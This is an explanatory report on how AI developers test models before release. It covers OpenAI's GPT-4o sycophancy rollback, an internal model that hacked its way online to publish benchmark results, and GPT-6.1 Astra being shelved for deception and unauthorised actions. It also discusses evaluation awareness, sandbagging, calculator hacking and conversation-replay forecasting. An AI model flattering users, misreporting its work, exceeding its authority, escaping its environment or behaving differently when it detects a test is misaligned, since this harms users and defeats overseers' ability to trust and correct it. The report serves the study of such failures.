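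These results come from one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some methods carry over better than others. They also don't claim that the methods would prevent reward hacking if other parts of training encouraged it. Anthropic had used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour that severe. It has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its release tests, similar to *ImpossibleBench*.

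### Keeping some tests for the final judgement

Tests that developers use in training cannot also serve as evidence that the model is safe, because a pass may show only that the model has learned those cases. A failure still reveals a problem that training didn't fix.

The rule also applies to tests that developers use to choose between versions. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, and each one misbehaves in 5% of situations. It tries every version on the same 50 scenarios. The chance that a particular version gets a perfect score is:

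0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%

The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ ≈ 80%

The company will probably find a version with a perfect score, even though no version is safer than the others. On 50 new scenarios, that version would misbehave two or three times on average. Kutasov and colleagues compared many sets of training data on the same dilemmas, so their separate audit is better evidence than their lowest scores on those dilemmas.

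A test-first team can follow this rule by writing two sets of tests before it builds anything. It uses one set during development and holds out the other to decide whether to release. If the held-out tests find a fault, the team can add them to the development set, but it then needs new ones to judge the repaired version. It should also keep held-out tests out of published material that could end up in a model's training data, as Gray Swan does with its scenarios.

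Held-out tests can still share the blind spots of the visible ones, and a model may still recognise them as tests.

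## Two OpenAI release decisions

A good test protects people only if someone acts on the result. OpenAI has explained two of its release decisions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in tests of whether it told the truth about its work and kept to its instructions.

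### Why GPT-4o began to flatter people

OpenAI described the April update as sycophantic, meaning its replies were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions. This is a hazard even when the wording is polite. For example, someone who tells a chatbot they plan to stop taking prescribed medicine may be in more danger from warm encouragement than from a rude reply.

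OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in a single model. The April update included changes to make better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and recent information. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

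Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the problem, just as Waymo's two rules for buses could each pass a separate test. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

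### Four checks before the launch

OpenAI tested the combined model in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to staff who spent time talking to it | Some said it felt slightly off |
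| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also checks for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and asks people to attack its models, but it does this mainly for its most advanced models and risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also discourages sycophancy. Researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not yet added that work to its release process. A risk-based test plan should have included a test for such a well-known hazard.

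The A/B test could not fill the gap because it measured approval, which the training had just rewarded. If a company trains a model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, a rise in those ratings mostly confirms that the training worked. In the covariance model of Littlewood and colleagues, such a test tends to miss the same faults as the training.

Approval ratings are also a poor way to find rare harm. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone considering a rash decision, and the new version handles all of these badly. Even if all of those users clicked thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 100,000 ratings for each version and approval near 50%, chance alone would often shift the difference between the versions by 0.2 points. Many of those users would probably click thumbs-up anyway, because the model had agreed with them.

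A direct test would have been easy to write. Testers could have written 200 messages in which a user announces a bad idea, then counted how often each version approved. If the old version approved of 20 bad ideas and the new one approved of 60, the change would be clear without statistical analysis. The test would also need some good ideas, because otherwise a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

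### The decision to launch

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Their work, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", is meant to notice what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. But they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later said this "was the wrong call". Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

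OpenAI had some reason to launch the update, since a few testers will dislike the tone of almost any new model, and a company that stopped every time would rarely release anything. But it could have delayed the update while it found out what the testers disliked. OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update, and does not mention trying to turn the testers' unease into a test.

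### From rollout to rollback

The problem became clear soon after the update reached everyone:

- **Thursday 24 April 2025:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the rollout and began two days of monitoring.
- **Sunday 27 April:** It concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect.
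- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Monitoring live use revealed in a weekend what four earlier checks had missed, but by then ordinary users were testing the update without knowing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A larger A/B test might not have helped, because OpenAI would still have been measuring user approval.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would let volunteers try some models before launch, announce even small updates, and explain the updates' known limitations.

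OpenAI's most important promise was to treat deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was people's judgement and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and for hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact, mostly to track progress.

### What the update may have done to users

OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy can cause distress and raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The company did not identify anyone the April version had harmed or estimate how many people it might have harmed.

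Lawsuits over GPT-4o have made more serious allegations. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The boy died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the case involves earlier versions of GPT-4o and isn't evidence of the update's effects.

It would be hard to prove that the update itself caused harm. The faulty version was fully available for only about three days before the rollback began, and people had used other versions of GPT-4o before and after it. A claimant would need records of what this version wrote and some reason to think that another version would have answered differently. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update probably limited the harm but also left little evidence of how much there was.

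### A model taken back from OpenAI's own staff

By 2026, OpenAI's employees were using some models for practical work before customers had access to them. This is a kind of field test with a small group of users, but a model that can act on a computer may still affect people outside the company.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn one of these models from staff because of its behaviour. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI had told the model to keep its results on a benchmark private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI also recorded other cases of misbehaviour. Researchers looked for better ways to control the model while it was withdrawn, and OpenAI restored access after improving its safeguards. One employee welcomed the withdrawal of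 a popular system even though it slowed the company's own work.

No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model. California's SB 53, then in force, requires large AI developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but sets no minimum standard for managing them. OpenAI announced the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Meanwhile, it publicly celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour.

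The withdrawal only partly meets the standard of catching a danger before it causes harm. OpenAI found the danger and changed its decision before the public could use the model, but the model had already broken out of its permitted environment.

OpenAI has since divided a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, so the first review comes before employees start using the model (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

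### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent.

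According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the shelved model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by going ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes by trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

Each failure makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a company's customer records, and the agent deletes some that look like duplicates. The user can restore them from a backup if the agent reports the deletion, but may not discover the loss for months if it reports only that the records are tidy.

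According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal did not name them. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how much more often the model misbehaved.

OpenAI already had tests for this kind of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document dated 3 September for the preceding model, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. One test deals with deception in coding work, and another gives the model a broken search tool. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company could see that the next version had got worse.

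Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra also dealt with an earlier problem known as "model laziness". Perhaps training that discourages a model from giving up also encourages it to carry on without permission, but OpenAI had not established this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

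Jain explained the decision publicly, but published accounts don't identify who made it. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Those words suggest that people weighed the results rather than letting a single score stop the release automatically. OpenAI has since written that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

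The timing made the cancellation commercially damaging. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and its rival Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. But OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be cautious. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just supported calls for slower AI development. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. It is impossible to say whether the same test results would have stopped the release in a quieter month.

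### What the stricter rules cost

OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. It now wants stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout training, and has begun writing safety cases like those Waymo prepares for its cars. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases a long-term aim, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

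OpenAI has also lost training time to safety precautions. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to strengthen its security. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that, according to Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, staff couldn't proceed with a training run until it met the new requirements. In September, the company announced another halt, this time to training its top models on tasks that involved outside tools. It had resumed that training by mid-November, after cutting the models off from the internet.

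OpenAI also complains of a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company said it had accepted this disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals had to slow down. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

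None of these statements includes an estimate of the losses from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay for customers seems to have been short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so people who had expected a new model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer. The company's lost staff time and computing may have been a larger loss than the delay, and customers never received whatever GPT-6.1 did best.

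### The model that came next

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of how high a standard OpenAI had set. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the model as the company's most capable for complex professional work.

The safety results were mixed. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but both were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. The "Blocker Deception" test in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this behaviour.

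OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of that reporting. The two decisions may still be consistent, because the decline may have been small and GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at staying within its authority. But the summary compares GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6 Astra, so readers can't check how it compares with GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz is more critical and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve.

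OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and was the first it had released to reach the "High" level in AI self-improvement. It responded to these risks with stronger safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, then, OpenAI's release decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour, which may be harder to contain than dangerous capabilities, because a user who gives an agent access to files has already removed part of the protection.

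### Who could stop a release

The table compares the two release decisions with the withdrawal of the internal model.

| | GPT-4o update | Internal model | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a test for the hazard? | No | Not published; the behaviour emerged in use | Yes, for closely related behaviour |
| Could the evidence stop the release? | In principle, but OpenAI had no rule that it must | It led OpenAI to withdraw the model from staff | Yes |
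| Who could overrule it? | OpenAI, which did | OpenAI | OpenAI, which did not |
| Who had used the model? | ChatGPT's users | OpenAI's staff | No customers |

Having a relevant test probably made the biggest difference. In 2025, the people who wanted to delay GPT-4o had only a feeling that the model was slightly off, while the numbers were favourable. In 2026, Jain could show that a model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. An expensive delay is much easier to defend with a result like that than with a feeling.

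The second difference was how the result affected the decision to launch. In April 2025, OpenAI would have recorded a poor score for deception as part of its overall progress, but the score would not have directly blocked the launch. Seventeen months later, deception was one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled a major release. OpenAI appears to have kept its May 2025 promise in at least this case, though one cancellation isn't enough to tell how often it launches despite other failures.

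The company still made the final decision in all three cases. A release gate that the developer controls can work well, but the developer can also lower the pass mark without outsiders learning of it. OpenAI could make this harder by publishing the pass mark before it tests a model and naming anyone who approves an exception.

### The harm that didn't happen

The GPT-4o update left evidence of its faults because people used it, but nobody can measure the harm that OpenAI avoided by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model might have deleted important files and hidden this from thousands of users, or customers might have noticed little difference from GPT-6 Astra, in which case the delay achieved almost nothing.

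A company's managers can see the cost of a cancelled launch in lost sales and idle staff, but they can't see the accidents it prevented. After several harmless releases, the tests may start to look too strict, even if they stopped the one model that would have caused serious trouble.

Test scores would narrow the range of guesses about the missing figure, though they can't supply it. If OpenAI published the rates of deception and unauthorised action for GPT-6 Astra, the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could see how much worse the shelved model was and how much the replacement had improved. They could then estimate how many more bad outcomes to expect from a given number of tasks, if the test tasks resembled what customers ask for.

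## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misbehaved during testing. If the model had recognised the tests and behaved well in them, OpenAI might have released it. QASymphony claimed in a 2016 post that constant automated tests would expose an AI that behaves one way with testers and another with the public. Such tests work only if the AI can't tell them from real use, but current models can often tell the difference.

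### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this ability systematically. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and extends it to newer models. Both teams measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The highest scores in the 2025 study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

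Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Larger models also seem to be better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in several families of downloadable models.

The researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of everyday behaviour. A model might recognise a test when asked but otherwise never consider the question. How often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning gives a lower limit. In one set of tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 reports that the share of tests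 in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from real ones to some extent.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can study how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by finding the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, then strengthening or suppressing it. Li and colleagues cite several such experiments, including Anthropic's on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, in which the change affected how safely the model behaved. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in one such study, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Models that mention a test often behave more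 safely, as the three downloadable models did in Alt's robot experiments.

A model that believes nothing around it is real may instead do things it would otherwise avoid, as happened in Anthropic's hacking tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. The report also acknowledges that Anthropic's models changed their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised an evaluation.

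This evidence means that a good score on a test that is obviously a test may be a poor guide to how the model treats its users. It doesn't show that any released model is following a hidden plan.

Testers can make a test less obvious. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models met the hazard immediately and often suspected a test, so Alt placed one or two ordinary tasks before the hazard. OpenAI's researchers tried a more direct solution by using messages that real people had already written.

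### The replay, step by step

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
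4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions for each, and record how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecast.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a rash, receives an answer, and then asks whether to stop taking a medicine. The unreleased model reads the whole exchange and writes its own answer to the last question. The user never sees that answer, so nobody can act on it if the advice is bad. In an A/B test, some users would receive it.

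The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that took place between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information before using the conversations. They included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, the programming tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

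For each model, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate speech or reinforcing a delusion. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tool use, and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had previously led models to misbehave. The other used the last model's rate of misbehavior as the prediction for the new one.

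The replay was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. When the real rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no unsafe responses from any model and so could not predict a direction. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

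It is harder to predict how often a problem will occur. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
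| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using web search as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, because it showed the problem tripling. But the forecast for using web search as a calculator was about 21 times too low, while assuming the rate hadn't changed would have given an error of about threefold.

Over all 20 categories, the replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rates were hard to improve on as predictions. The replay was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A company can't know before release which categories will change.

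To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced the model's real rates, so any difference had to come from the set-up or from chance. The set-up caused most of the largest errors, including the one for web search. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected that difference.

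The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the replay and registered a new set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The published comparison uses the April forecasts. The team couldn't have adjusted these to match the results, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

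The March forecasts were also no better than assuming the old rates still held, and their advantage over the challenging prompts could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors in the comparison, both of which had made the replay look better than it was.

### The fault it could have caught

The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The researchers call this calculator hacking and class it as a form of reward hacking.

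When the researchers replayed conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the behaviour. They conclude that OpenAI would have found it before release by running the same audit. That is encouraging, but this is only one fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it. A better test would be to plant several unfamiliar faults in a model, some of them rare, and count how many an audit team found without knowing what to look for.

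The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. It covered about 700,000 conversations, in which a fault at the study's detection threshold of 0.003% would appear about 20 times. The claim also depends on the assumption that the audit detects any new fault that appears at least ten times.

Calculator hacking misleads users about where an answer came from, but it is a fairly mild hazard. Users already had GPT-5.1, so it isn't an example of catching a danger before harm. OpenAI says the method has informed its release decisions, so it may have caught such a danger, but the study doesn't report that a replay stopped or delayed a release.

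### Whether the model can tell a replay from real use

The clearest advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

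The researchers also monitored GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The table gives the share of cases in which it mentioned an alignment test, or reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing it, which they call metagaming.

| | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about grading or oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within 2.6 times those in real use.

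Suppose a deceptive model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real. If it were as good as GPT-5.2 at telling tests from real conversations, it would misbehave about once in 100 conversations with users and nearly as often in replays, but at most about once in 9,000 standard tests. Replaying real conversations is therefore a much better way to pursue QASymphony's idea than running many standard tests.

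However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that they don't sound like its own. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a transcript with another model's, the original model still affected how much the transcript seemed like a test. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI did. A model that intends to behave well only when observed could still look for these small differences.

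### Replaying the work of coding agents

Conversations are fairly easy to replay because the model only has to write an answer. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in response to one request, such as reading files, running programs and contacting other services. By the time of the replay, those files and services may have changed. An unreleased model allowed to act on the live systems could also delete data or leak secrets.

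Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the result of each action. They tested this on about 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- The record of the original session, so that the same action would get the same result, including any errors.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed environment where the simulator could run commands.
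- A searchable collection of results from other sessions, showing what real ones look like.
- Read-only access to network services.

To check the realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and a more capable model might notice clues it missed.

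The researchers then had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the new model may take quite different steps from those in the record, and the simulator then has to invent more of the results.

Simulated tools would also have kept OpenAI's models away from Hugging Face in July 2026, but a simulator would probably not have reproduced the unknown weaknesses that the models used to escape.

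### Replays by people outside the company

Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations with ChatGPT. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

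Public conversations from WildChat were less useful than recent private data but still informative. In the main study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%. Replaying WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate.

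The results were much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 categories in this group, and by one measure the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

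Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. The resulting ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both. However, both methods may be measuring general quality rather than the rare, serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to find.

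### What a replay can miss

A replay of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, a form of importance sampling. They also recommend keeping tests designed for extreme situations, because replay is better suited to measuring ordinary misbehaviour.

Replaying old conversations also reveals little about a model's new abilities. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT can make bank payments. Few people will have asked the old version to pay a bill, so the replay won't show whether the new one pays the wrong person. Old conversations are likely to be least useful for testing the most capable new models, which may also have the least familiar faults.

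People's use of a model changes over time, even when the model gains no new abilities. The researchers found that the rate of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model arrived. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers now think that using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

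The grader may be the most serious weakness because it needs to read the model's reasoning to judge several categories. For example, the study defines inventing facts as presenting something as true when the reasoning indicates that it isn't. If future models reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions, the grader could miss such cases.

Checking the forecast after release would not reveal this problem, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half of all dangerous answers in both the replay and real use, the forecast will still look accurate. GPT-5 also graded its own replies and those of its successors. Anthropic's guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, lists grading by a related model as a common fault in tests and recommends comparing automated grades with human experts' grades. OpenAI had already validated its graders for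 earlier safety reports, but such checks need repeating as models change.

### Conversations that go wrong slowly

Anthropic raised a different problem in a post on 13 November 2026. It argued that people get harmful information from models by escalating gradually, so "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A test with only one message cannot detect this. An earlier academic paper, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024), made a similar criticism of tests that don't change in response to the model.

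Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time. If the model being tested gives an inappropriate answer at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

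This way of scoring can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad answer to each message, and the chances are independent. Over ten messages, its chance of giving at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If a manipulative user becomes more persuasive with each message, the chance will be higher. Testers should therefore compare models on conversations of the same length.

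Alt's robot experiments also suggest that a single answer can be misleading. The models chose the dangerous action in 21% of trials when they gave one answer or plan, and in 43% when they acted step by step and saw the results. In one task, the only free place to put a knife was a child's toy box. The models put it there in 4 of 240 trials when they answered all at once, and in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step.

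OpenAI's replay partly addresses Anthropic's criticism. It generates only one reply, but that reply can follow a long conversation. If a real user spent four messages building up to a romance scam, the new model answers the fifth with the earlier conversation in its context. For an agent, the one reply can also include a long series of actions.

A replay can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had written the earlier replies. If the old model refused the second message and the user gave up, the replay can't show that the new model would have agreed to that message and then to a third. If the old model instead gradually gave in, the new one starts from a conversation full of bad answers that it might never have written. Replayed robot recordings have the same limitation.

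This is especially important for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. A replay could have shown the April 2025 update praising a bad idea, if the audit flagged the praise as a problem, but not a user becoming more confident over an evening of such replies. One of the study's less accurate forecasts was for a related problem. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as the replay predicted, though the researchers don't attribute that error to using a single reply.

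Williams and colleagues tried continuing the simulation for several turns, but in early experiments this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result doesn't refute Anthropic, because the estimates are average rates across ordinary traffic. Patient manipulators are probably a tiny part of that traffic, so a method could predict the average well and still miss nearly all of them.

Simulated conversations can focus on those users, but they make it easier for the model to recognise a test. Petri also uses invented conversations of several turns, and Anthropic added measures to make them more realistic for this reason when it updated the tool, according to *Petri 2.0* (2026). Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests also warns that simulated users may not behave like real ones. A company could reduce both problems by having a simulated user continue a real conversation that had begun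 to turn dangerous. It would still need to check whether real users behave as the simulated one does.

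## Whether testing keeps pace with capability

Conversations with an old model reveal little about what a new one can do, and other tests also become less useful as systems improve. A test can become so easy that it no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, or a model's work can become too long to check. Results can go out of date before anyone uses them. Even if testing stays as good as it was, rare faults become regular events as the number of users and miles traveled grows.

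### Tests that no longer rule anything out

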